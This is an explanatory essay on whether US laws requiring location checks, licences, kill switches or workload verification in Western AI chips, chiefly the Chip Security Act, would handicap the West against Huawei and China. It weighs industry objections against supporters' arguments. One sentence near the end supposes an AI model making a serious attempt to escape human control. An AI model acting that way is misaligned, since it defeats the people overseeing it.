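# Would governing only Western AI chips handicap the West in a race with China?

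## Governance features in AI chips and the reach of American law

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. That arithmetic is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers, and an AI chip does thousands of multiplications at once where an ordinary processor does a few. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, its data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, originally developed for video games), and the Chinese company Huawei designs a competing line called Ascend. A developer trains a large model by running thousands of linked chips in a data centre for weeks or months, then needs more chips to serve the model to users. More computing power lets a developer train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers, so governments that care who leads in AI also care where the chips go.

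The United States has tried for years to keep Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China, but The Standard reports that Chinese companies have repeatedly found ways around the restrictions. Some buy through middlemen in third countries. Several proposals would address this, and other concerns about who trains which AI models, with governance features. These are hardware, firmware (the low-level software built into a device) or software, on or beside an AI chip, that let someone verify or limit where the chip runs and what it does. The technical literature calls them hardware-enabled mechanisms. A one-sided mandate is a law that requires these features on chips designed in the United States or allied countries but not on Chinese designs. The handicap objection is that such a mandate would weaken Western firms relative to their Chinese rivals. The strength of the objection depends a good deal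 on which feature the law requires, and on which chips.

### Four kinds of feature

Location verification tests whether a chip is where its owner says it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres of cable away (200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2). A slow reply proves little, because network congestion can also delay the reply from a chip that is where its owner says it is.

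Licences and off-switches go further by limiting a chip's use. A licence here is a signed digital permit that expires after a set time or amount of computing, and a chip without a valid permit slows down or stops. An off-switch slows or stops the chip by direct command.

Workload verification checks what kind of computation a chip has performed, for example whether it was used to train a large model or only to answer users' questions. In one approach, the chip keeps signed records of its work, and an inspector re-runs a sample of the recorded steps to see whether the results match.

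A guarantee processor is a separate secure processor that sits beside the AI chip and checks or enforces agreed rules. It is the most ambitious of the four ideas, since a single one could in principle handle location checks, licensing and workload checks.

The arguments over cost also use three technical terms. Overhead is the share of a chip's useful computing work lost to running a feature. If a job takes 100 hours without the feature and 105 with it, the overhead is 1 − 100/105, or about 4.8 per cent. Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by which a chip proves its identity or what software it runs. Without it, a smuggler could have another machine answer in the chip's place. Confidential computing means running work in a protected, encrypted part of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read. Combined with attestation, it could let an outsider confirm which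 program ran without seeing the data inside.

### Why an American mandate stops short of Huawei

A company that wants to export an advanced AI chip from the United States needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. The Congressional Budget Office notes in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that there is no presumption of approval, so the Bureau can attach conditions that the exporter must meet. Huawei designs its Ascend chips in China and sells them there without an American licence, so the Bureau cannot impose licence conditions on those sales. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column opposing new export controls, puts Huawei's shipments of these chips within China at 572,000 in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

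A foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology or software. It is an effective threat against suppliers who need American tools or customers, but it would do little to make Huawei add a location checker to a chip for a Chinese buyer. The Commerce Department put Huawei on its trade blacklist in 2019 and has little left to withhold if the company refuses.

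### The Chip Security Act

The proposal nearest to becoming law is the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447 and S. 1705), which aims to stop chips legally exported from the United States from being diverted to China. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the House bill in May 2025 with Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, and others. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate companion. As introduced, the House bill gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before it could be exported, re-exported from one foreign country to another, or transferred within a foreign country (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

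People still cite the 180 days, but the drafters dropped them early. A marked-up draft from July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), replaces them with one year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's summary says that version would require exporters to build security mechanisms into the supply chain, which could include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. Three months later, Huizenga offered a full text with the same options as an addition to the annual defence bill. That text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is the best guide to the Act's later form, though its details may differ from what the committee passed. For example, Asianet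 Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes a reporting duty on manufacturers in the March version, while the June text lets the Secretary decide on reporting.

| | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must establish | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
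| Deadline | One year | One year, with a report to Congress by day 210 and proposed rules by day 270 |
| Reporting | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | The final rule may require reports when a check fails |
| Further features after a study | The Secretary must require those judged appropriate | The Secretary may require them |
| Waiver on competitiveness grounds | Only after a foreign direct product rule has failed to solve the problem; 7 days' notice to Congress | After findings on competitiveness, national security and the failure of other export powers; 30 days' notice, with figures |
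| Chips inside the United States | No express exclusion | Express exclusion |

Most of these changes loosen the duty. The change in what a mechanism must establish matters most for the handicap objection, because a company need not add anything to its chips to show that nobody has diverted them. Huizenga's June text accepts periodic on-site audits or inventories. It also accepts a written "attestation", in the legal rather than cryptographic sense, that every chip is accounted for. The attestation must come from an American-headquartered company or another that the Secretary deems reliable, and an American-headquartered company or its subsidiaries must keep continuous control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. The text also allows location checks by timed messages to a trusted server, using secure software or firmware, and other methods that provide enough confidence. The Secretary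 may require different mechanisms for different regions and parties. An American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Europe could plausibly comply through paperwork, while a little-known reseller in a smuggling hub might have to turn on location checks.

The duty covers advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, as defined by the Commerce Department's control categories (3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z and related entries), along with functionally equivalent items. The June text limits it to products designed or marketed for data centres. Gaming cards, ordinary central processors and network switches fall outside it, as do firms that only fabricate chips to other people's designs. The definition does not depend on nationality, so an Ascend chip with enough performance would fit it. Such a chip escapes the duty because the duty arises only on an export, re-export or transfer that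 falls under American export law.

A set of "rules of construction" limits how officials and courts may read the Act. They may not read it as directing the Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's capability or functionality. The text gives kill switches and geofencing, which would make a chip work only inside an approved area, as examples. They also may not read it as directing the Secretary to mandate location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. The July 2025 draft had both limits in similar words. Under these limits, the Act does not direct the Secretary to require the features that would most obviously make a Western chip worse than its rivals. The limits are weaker than a prohibition because they concern what the Act directs the Secretary to do. The wording is less clear about whether they also stop a Secretary from choosing to require such a feature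 later.

That question remains open because the Act also requires a study of further features. Within two years of enactment, and every year for three years after that, the Secretary must assess possible enhancements, including ways to stop people from tampering with chips or disabling them and any other suitable method of preventing unauthorised use. The assessment must cover each method's effect on chip performance, the new vulnerabilities it might introduce, and what it would cost someone to defeat it at scale. The July 2025 draft also contains workload verification and methods to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips, but deleted and inserted wording run together there, so it is hard to tell whether the drafters were keeping or striking these two items. The June 2026 text names neither, though its catch-all wording could still cover them.

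The Secretary may turn an enhancement into a requirement at any time up to two years after completing an assessment. If the Act became law at the end of 2026 with these periods unchanged, the basic duty would take effect by the end of 2027. A requirement based on the first study could arrive as late as the end of 2030, and one based on the last study as late as the end of 2033. These dates matter in judging the Act's effect on a race because the first duty would come quickly and rely on techniques feasible on the day of enactment, while more demanding requirements could come years later.

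The drafters plainly anticipated the handicap objection. The June text requires the Secretary to compare foreign AI chips with American ones every year. The Secretary may waive any of the Act's requirements, but only after finding that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security interests, and that existing export-control powers have not dealt with the volume of foreign chips outside the rules. The Secretary must also give Congress a quantitative justification at least 30 days before a waiver. A Secretary would have trouble meeting that test with only a suspicion that the rules were costing Nvidia some sales.

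### Where the Act stands

Supporters and opponents both cite the race with China. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Chip Security Act, its chairman, Brian Mast, called the bill a matter of "winning the AI Arms Race", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Supporters have since sought to pass it through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, to which legislators often attach measures that might not get a vote alone. By 11 November 2026 the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act, The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Two other bills accompanied it. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over exports of advanced chips, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The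 Trump administration had discussed the measures with legislators but had not endorsed them.

In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last legislator whose consent the plan needed, had agreed to include all three in the final defence bill. Eastland cited unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, who said that the three bills had changed very little. The negotiators had not yet released the final text, and Congress had not yet passed the package. It will probably pass, since Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for half a century. That same week, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to run its location-tracking software, Fleet Intelligence.

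### Export-only and universal mandates

The Chip Security Act covers only exported chips, so it does not apply to the chips an American developer would use to train its models in Texas. Other proposals would put governance features in every advanced chip, including those used in the United States. Verifying an international limit on AI training requires this wider coverage, because American data centres host much of the world's largest-scale training. Workload verification and guarantee processors are mainly part of these universal schemes, while location verification is mainly a tool of export control.

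The handicap objection applies differently to universal and export-only mandates. If, for illustration, a feature had an overhead of 5 per cent, an American developer with 100,000 chips at home would immediately lose the equivalent of 5,000 chips under a universal mandate, while a Chinese competitor using Ascend chips would lose nothing. An export-only mandate would leave the developer's home capacity intact but could do damage through lost sales. A buyer in the Gulf or Southeast Asia might prefer a chip without tracking, and Nvidia would then have less revenue to spend on its next design. This effect would be slower and less direct, and each step is open to dispute.

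Rules for exported chips could still affect American companies and customers in two ways. First, American companies own data centres abroad, and the chips in them count as exports even when the owner, the developer and the model are all American, although the option of a written statement may spare those chips any overhead. Second, a chip designer that sells one product everywhere may build a feature into every unit. The engineering time and any security flaw the feature introduced would then affect the home market too, even if American customers never switched the feature on. Requiring them to switch it on would take a different law, because the Act's power to add further features covers only chips that are in a foreign country or on their way to one.

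## The case that one-sided rules hand China an advantage

People who hold the handicap objection think one-sided rules would make the United States harm itself while China gave up nothing. If an American law required Nvidia to put a governance feature in its chips while Huawei sold chips without one, Nvidia's engineers would spend months on something no customer had asked for. The chips would lose a little speed and give hackers a new target. Foreign buyers would begin to wonder what Washington could see, and Huawei's sales staff would encourage those doubts. American developers would end up with slightly worse chips than they could have had, in a race they may only just be winning.

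### Who makes the argument

Much of the published case comes from companies that would have to comply, or from their trade associations. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, rejects "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warns that rushing such features into law could undermine trust in American chips and erode American competitiveness. The association represents the American chip industry, including Nvidia. In CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, an unnamed former official of the association says that Nvidia's general counsel came to dominate it, and that Nvidia vetoed even polite acknowledgements of national security concerns.

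The Information Technology Industry Council has a broader membership, including companies that sell AI models, software and cloud services. Mike Flynn gave its view in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, a week before the House Foreign Affairs Committee was due to consider the bill. TechNet, another technology trade association, makes a similar case but puts more emphasis on foreign governments' control over their own data. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which has long opposed encryption backdoors, criticised the original 2025 bill mainly on security grounds.

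Nvidia also made its own case in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which opposes any built-in control that could disable a chip without its user's consent. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*, the company published it in August 2025, days after China's internet regulator announced an investigation into whether Nvidia's H20 chips contained tracking or shutdown features. Nvidia therefore needed to reassure Chinese customers as well as persuade American legislators.

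These companies stand to lose money, which is a good reason to check their claims, but they also know their chips better than anyone in Congress does. Still, the industry's public position that location tracking is infeasible has become hard to defend. Bill Foster, the Democrat who helped introduce the House bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this" about the tracking measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But the location tool that Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to use already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs in November 2026, by the company's count in CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.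 Tracking could still be expensive or hurt sales.

### The four premises

The objection needs four premises:

1. The features cost something, whether in computing work, money, security or customers' trust.
2. Only Western firms pay.
3. The race is close enough for that cost to matter.
4. Nothing gained makes up for it.

The conclusion is that a one-sided mandate weakens Western firms against Chinese rivals enough to worry about. The first two premises do not establish this alone, because a country can bear a cost that its rivals do not share without becoming weaker, as when it pays for a navy. If *c* is the cost to the West and *g* is what the West gains, both measured relative to China, the West loses ground only when *c* is larger than *g*. Premise 4 is that *c* is larger, and premise 3 is that the difference is large compared with the West's lead.

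The industry texts vary in how much of this they argue for:

| | 1. Features cost something | 2. Only Western firms pay | 3. The race is close | 4. No gain makes up for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor Industry Association | Asserts | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| DQIndia (Flynn) | Asserts, as lost trust | Asserts | Asserts for sales, especially in developing countries | Asserts that better enforcement would do more |
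| TechNet | Asserts | Asserts | Unstated | Asserts that better enforcement would do more |
| Center for Cybersecurity Policy | Asserts | Implies | Asserts | Doubts that location checks would work |
| Nvidia | Asserts for kill switches and backdoors | Unstated | Unstated | Asserts for kill switches and backdoors |

None of them quantifies the burden. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law comes closest to describing it, listing extra components, higher power consumption and processing overhead. It argues that even slight performance losses matter at scale. The total loss does grow with the number of chips, but the proportional delay need not. If overhead takes up 5 per cent of processing capacity, a 95-day training run takes 100 days (95 ÷ 0.95), whether it uses a thousand chips or a hundred thousand. The better argument from scale is that chips in a large training run usually work in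 step, so a feature that occasionally stalls one chip can hold up thousands of others.

Flynn points to a different kind of harm, distrust among allies. He calls their existing worries about American technology "unfounded" but expects a tracking mandate to make them worse. Unfounded worries can lose sales as easily as justified ones, but they don't depend on a mandate. *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms* (Durdu, 2025), a commentary for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, was already citing allegations of backdoors in the H20 when no American law required any tracking. With a mandate, people making such allegations could point to a real tracking requirement, so Flynn may be right that it would add to the damage. But he cannot attribute all the distrust of American chips to the mandate.

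Premise 2 holds for chip designers, since Huawei would not have to install anything. It is weaker for AI developers, because Chinese developers also use Western chips. Some rent time on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes. A feature that slowed those chips would also slow the Chinese developers renting them. This matters less as Washington closes off such rentals, which Eastland reports began with a new Commerce Department rule in November 2026.

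Both sides of the debate use premise 3. In September 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said of China, "They're nanoseconds behind us", and argued that Nvidia should therefore compete there (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Supporters of the Act start from the same rivalry. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from a group that favours tighter export controls, points to smuggled American chips powering Chinese AI models. If the race is close, a small loss of Western computing power could matter, but so could a modest number of smuggled chips, so a close race does not by itself favour the objection.

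Premise 4 therefore carries much of the weight, and the critics have real arguments for it. Some location methods rely on what a device reports about itself, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law says these are easy to fake. It adds that methods based on timing are often too unreliable to give a precise position. Even a correct location can mislead. A server in Singapore might belong to Google, or to a shell company training a model for a Chinese owner. TechNet observes that many secure data centres are "air-gapped", meaning cut off from outside networks, so their chips could not answer a remote check at all. (The later text of the Act would accept on-site audits, which would help with this last problem.)

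Nvidia went further in October 2026, when it called the known diversion of controlled American products insignificant beside the capacity China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). If that is right, even perfect location checks would achieve little. But Nvidia was counting only the diversion that the authorities and the press had found, and one thing location checks are meant to reveal is how much has gone undetected.

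The critics also propose other ways to get the same benefit. Flynn would give the Bureau of Industry and Security more money and staff. Since July 2025, trade groups have asked Congress to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops technical standards, test the techniques before any law requires them. Both proposals are sensible, but Flynn's could work alongside the Act, since an inspector with a list of chips that have failed a location check would probably catch more smugglers than one without it.

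The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) rejects premise 4. It finds that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls, with faster approval and larger shipments for more partner countries. If so, chipmakers would get some of the gain themselves through extra sales. But the finding doesn't oblige the Commerce Department to approve those sales, so companies would take on a definite duty in return for a possible benefit.

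### Developers and chipmakers

A mandate could harm Western AI developers and chipmakers in different ways. Developers lose computing power if a feature slows their chips. Chipmakers lose the engineering time spent building the feature and the customers who dislike it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law makes both complaints, saying that overhead would slow the development of frontier models and that constant monitoring of chips' locations would draw resources away from research. The trade associations talk mostly about lost customers.

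TechNet explains in the most detail how chipmakers might lose those customers. Many countries have strict laws on where companies may store and process data. A foreign government might think a remote check lets Washington see into systems on its soil, even if no user data left the site. It could then restrict American hardware or require a local alternative. Either step would hurt American chipmakers even if the check used no measurable computing power.

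An export-only law applies to American developers mainly when they build data centres abroad. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* names Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies planning to do so.

The interests of the two groups can even conflict. If a feature takes up 5 per cent of every chip's computing capacity, a developer needs about 5.3 per cent more chips to do the same job (1 ÷ 0.95), so the chipmaker can sell more. In 2025 Nvidia led the lobbying that kept the Gain AI Act out of the annual defence bill. Eastland describes the act as a way to give American companies first claim on AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. That priority would have left Nvidia less free to choose its customers. Showing that a rule is bad for Nvidia is therefore not enough to show that it is bad for American AI.

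### Mandates that grow

A critic can accept that a location check costs almost nothing and still oppose it because they expect Congress to require more. Flynn's evidence is that "the latest version" of the Act raised the possibility of requiring "workload verification methods". He fears that foreign buyers would think they had to report their computing tasks to the American government.

His example does not show growth, because the bill's original text of May 2025, reproduced by Congress.wiki, already listed workload verification among the topics the Commerce Department had to study. It also required the department to write requirements for any further mechanism it identified. Since then the drafters have mostly loosened the duty, and the June 2026 text does not name workload verification.

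Foster's plans are better evidence. Before the bill was introduced, he told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. The bill left that out. Infobae reports that in November 2026 he said he would propose it again the following year, in a form that would make every advanced chip check its licence before going online. His party had just won control of both chambers of Congress. President Trump could still veto the proposal, but it is no longer a remote prospect.

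Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose a location check uses 0.1 per cent of a chip's computing work, a licensing system would use 3 per cent, and passing a location mandate makes a licensing mandate 20 percentage points more likely. The expected overhead from passing the location mandate is then 0.1 + (0.20 × 3) = 0.7 per cent, seven times the overhead of the location check alone.

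The 20 points are the *increase* in likelihood that the first law causes, and this is the weakest part of the argument. Foster wanted licensing before any location law existed, and he might get it without one. A location mandate could help him because it would give each exported chip a registered identity and a secure way to respond to queries, and the Commerce Department would have staff experienced in handling the responses. A licensing system needs all of these. But location checks that worked would weaken the case for anything harsher. The first effect seems likely to be stronger, because agencies and legislators tend to build on existing systems, but nobody has measured either.

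### Flaws that only Western chips would have

An attacker can probe any code that answers messages from outside for weaknesses. If every AI chip had the same weakness, each country would have a reason to want it fixed. But if only Western chips had it, a Chinese intelligence agency could exploit it without worrying that China's own chips were exposed to the same attack.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law says an attacker who broke into a location system might learn where the American government and military keep their chips, since chipmakers sell the same products at home and abroad. It says an attacker who took over a kill switch could do far worse, by shutting down hospitals or infrastructure that relied on those chips. Old chips might keep their flaws long after the rules had changed. Nvidia compares building in a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking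 brake after selling the car.

Both texts cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in means of government access. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, exposed a design flaw that let users keep the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access. Hardly anyone adopted the chip. The flaw did not let a stranger listen in, although the Center says that it allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. The episode is still a warning about government-designed security features, but a user exploiting the flaw was more like a smuggler who fools a location check than a hacker who seizes control of a chip.

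The main reply is that a location check can work without controlling the chip. Nvidia's own tool uses an open-source program on the server, which reads operating data and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). A read-only program has no command to stop a chip. Foster has also said that much of the tracking technology is already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. If so, requiring companies to use it would add less risk than requiring them to build something new. Some companies may see tracking as a protection. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two unnamed sources who say Alphabet tracks its own AI chips to guard against theft and other breaches.

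This reply works well for software that only reads and reports, though it does not remove the risk. A bug in the program could give an intruder a way into the server, and a service that holds the locations of 100,000 chips is worth attacking. The reply does not work for licences and off-switches, which exist to let someone outside the data centre stop a chip. The added-vulnerability argument is strong for those features, and strongest for a universal mandate that would put them in American hospitals and laboratories. Nvidia similarly accepts optional software that the user controls and rejects hard-wired switches, although its new requirement for overseas cloud providers has made the software less optional.

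### Restraint and bargaining

The last extension of this case is a standard argument about arms control, and it applies to universal mandates. If the United States alone accepts checks on its AI training, China may have no reason to negotiate, because it would already have what it wants. The trade associations do not make this argument.

This payoff table shows the reasoning, with each side deciding whether to put governance features in its AI chips. The first number in each cell is the West's result and the second is China's. Higher numbers are better, but only their ranking matters, not how far apart they are.

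| | China adopts | China does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **West adopts** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **West does not adopt** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by not adopting, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both adopt than if neither does. The West loses bargaining power if it adopts first. Once the West has adopted by law, China gets 3 by joining and 4 by staying out, so it stays out. If the West instead offers to adopt only if China does too, China gets 3 by accepting and 2 by refusing, so it has a reason to accept.

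The table assumes the handicap objection, so it cannot be evidence for it. The 1 and the 4 in the top right corner are based on the assumption that the West hurts itself and helps China by adopting alone, and someone who rejects premise 4 would write different numbers there. The table also assumes that China prefers mutual adoption to none. If Beijing would refuse checks on its chips under any terms, the West would not lose a deal by moving first.

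Another assumption is that the West cannot reverse its choice. Congress could write a mandate that lapses after three years unless China adopts something equivalent. China would then choose between joining, for a payoff of 3, and letting the West drop out after three years, for a payoff of 2. The last assumption is that each side can tell whether the other has complied. Neither government is likely to trust workload verification that nobody has tried at scale, so someone has to build and test it before there can be a deal. A voluntary trial in a few data centres could do that without binding every American developer. The bargaining argument is a good reason to make a universal mandate conditional on China's response, but a much weaker reason to oppose developing the features. It has little bearing on location checks for exports, which restrict Chinese access to American chips far more than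 they restrict the United States.

### The questions of fact

Whether the objection succeeds depends on questions that evidence could at least narrow:

- How much of a chip's computing work does each feature use, and does the answer change when thousands of chips work in step?
- How much engineering time and compliance work would a mandate take, and would chipmakers or their customers pay for it?
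- Would foreign buyers really turn down a faster American chip because of tracking, and could Huawei supply them if they did?
- How long is the American lead, and how much of it would these losses use up?
- How much computing power do Chinese developers get from diverted chips, and how much of that would the features stop?

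## The case for starting with Western chips

People who want to start by putting governance features in Western chips answer the handicap objection in three ways. Some say the features cost very little and would help American firms sell more. Others want to build the capability now but restrict no one until rivals accept the same rules. A third group, many of whom work at AI companies, think AI development may need to slow down, so they don't count every loss of speed as a harm.

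### Verified exports in place of blanket bans

Export controls already cost American chipmakers sales. An official who cannot tell an honest buyer in Malaysia from a smuggler has to approve both or refuse both. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, the campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety, argues that broad bans push other countries to invest in Chinese technology, while open sales let smugglers supply China. If exporters could check where their chips were, it argues, Washington could approve more sales without supplying smugglers. This denies premise 4, that nothing gained makes up for the cost, because the companies that pay for tracking would also gain from it. The Fund also comes close to denying premise 1, because it expects a software update to be enough and says the update could not slow or stop a chip.

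The best evidence for the low cost is a prototype described in *The Chip Security Act* (2025), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation. A small team of software engineers built a location check for Nvidia's H100 in a few weeks, using publicly available software. The chip exchanges messages with a dozen or more servers in different places. Each reply time puts the chip somewhere inside a circle around one server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. The Foundation puts the median accuracy of such methods at about 60 miles. The prototype shows that a check can run on existing chips, though it leaves out much of what a chipmaker would have to do, such as supporting thousands of customers.

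Cheating is also harder than it sounds. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) explains that a smuggler can delay a signal but cannot speed it up. Delay makes the circles larger, so the chip could seem to be almost anywhere, which is itself suspicious. Dorsey also likes that the Act lets companies choose between physical checks and software.

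The bill's two lead sponsors also describe it as a way to increase sales. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, released by Senator Tom Cotton's office (2026), they wrote that new methods to combat diversion would help American companies "open new markets".

Six companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology made a similar case to congressional leaders on 18 June 2026. They argued that the Act would close gaps in export controls and make American chipmakers more competitive, according to an NBC News report relayed in ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026). *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, names GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis as signatories. It reports that the companies expected chipmakers to get faster export approvals and larger supply contracts. It also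 reports that the companies develop location-tracking technology and would benefit from the Act.

*The Chip Security Act* (2026), by GeoComply and an advocacy group called the American Security Fund, points out that the US Treasury already requires online financial services to know where their users are. GeoComply specialises in location checks for heavily regulated industries, so a similar duty for chips could give it a new market. Because of this commercial interest, the companies' letter is weak evidence that tracking would help Nvidia, but it is somewhat better evidence that suppliers are ready to do the work.

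*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had already worked out the exchange more fully, for a much more demanding feature. It proposes a security module in every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from running without current firmware and, where the rules required one, a valid operating licence. In return, the Commerce Department would commit in advance to giving companies that built the module better market access. It might promise to relax its presumption against sales to lower-risk customers in China, or not to extend export controls to more countries. The Chip Security Act offers companies no such commitment.

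CNAS also answered premise 2, that the rules would burden only Western firms. It observed in January 2024 that a few allied countries controlled the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so rules agreed among them would cover the whole frontier. That is harder to assume now that Huawei is shipping more chips. But FDD Action (2026) cites a former American official, Chris McGuire, who estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. A 5 per cent overhead would reduce a fivefold advantage to 4.75 times. This compares single chips, though, and Chinese developers can make up some of the difference by using more of them.

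This argument combines the ease of one proposal with the large reward of another. CNAS estimated that its module would take leading firms between 18 months and four years of technical work, mainly to make it withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. A location check takes far less work, but it gives officials a reason to lift only those bans that exist because of smuggling.

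Washington's newest restriction, announced by the Commerce Department on 17 November 2026, limits sending advanced chips to parts of Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The Standard reports that Chinese companies had used these countries to get computing power for training AI models, and some do this by renting chips that never leave the data centre. A location check wouldn't detect such rentals, because the chips are where they should be. To replace this kind of restriction, an exporter would have to show who was using the chips, or for what, which requires workload verification or strict customer checks.

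The Act's cheapest options may not be enough even to prevent smuggling. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post that disclaims legal expertise, notes that the bill allows periodic inspections and does not require random ones. A smuggler could prepare for periodic inspections. GeoComply cites a report in The Information that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used chips that had passed inspection in data centres abroad before they were dismantled and shipped to China. An official who had read that report would be reluctant to reward a company for passing a scheduled audit.

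Supporters also disagree about whether to relax the bans at all. Dorsey writes that the Act does not reduce the need for strong export controls, so American firms could face both the duty and the bans. The bill's text only stops people from reading the Act as requiring kill switches, so the CAIS Action Fund overstates the bill's protections when it says the text forbids them.

### Building the capability before any agreement

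Governments in an intense competition will not restrict their own AI industries without good evidence that their rivals are doing the same. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned, starts from this premise, and Nvidia's allies would probably agree with it.

Inspectors could supply the evidence, but an inspector who saw enough to check a training run might also learn how to copy it, which could make the race worse. A neutral body that kept the secrets would solve this if the United States and China could find one they both trusted. Petrie and colleagues think finding one would be extremely difficult, so they want hardware to supply the evidence instead.

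Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a guarantee processor, which could read everything going into or out of the chip. The processors could add up the computing done across thousands of chips and sign a statement that training a model had taken less than an agreed amount, without revealing the exact figure or the developer's methods. If someone tried to open the case, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys that the chip needs for signing.

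A signed statement is useful only if the other side believes it. A Chinese official who suspected a hidden American backdoor would ignore the signature and be unlikely to allow the chip into a Chinese data centre. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the design to be fully open source. Chinese experts could read the design documents, question any odd choices, and take sample chips apart to check that they matched the design. Each side would also want to monitor the factories. An export tracker only has to satisfy American officials, so it does not have to meet this standard.

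Trust also depends on who can change the rules. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the processor accept new firmware only when a minimum number of authorised parties have signed it. If four signatories came from the West and its allies and three from China and its partners, requiring five signatures would prevent either side from adding a rule alone, while requiring four would let the West do so. Owners could also keep a permanent right to return to a basic rule, such as a limit on how many chips can work together, so that nobody could use updates to impose ever stricter rules on them.

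Western developers would not have to accept any limits on their training before an agreement. CNAS likewise says that the features in its own proposal "need not be used immediately". This answer denies premise 2 for the restrictions, which would take effect for everyone at the same time, but not for the hardware. Western firms would still pay for the case, the processor and the engineering, and the 2024 report leaves open whether the package can be secure enough "without excessive impact on the price-performance".

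Starting development early would save time if governments suddenly wanted an agreement, for example after a model made a serious attempt to escape human control. Petrie and colleagues expect development to take several years. If the design took three years and data centres then replaced a quarter of their chips each year, work that began on the day of the agreement would put the feature in half the chips after five years. If the design were already finished, it would take two years. Seals, cameras and modified network cards on existing servers could shorten the wait, though they would be less secure.

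Petrie and colleagues sketch a path that begins with Western products. Customers who want to protect their data would pay for early versions, and American export rules would add to the demand. Governments would then require the technology in certain overseas data centres, and it would spread much further once the major powers wanted to coordinate. Part of this plan has already failed because it relied on the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of American export rules from January 2025 that the Trump administration withdrew that May.

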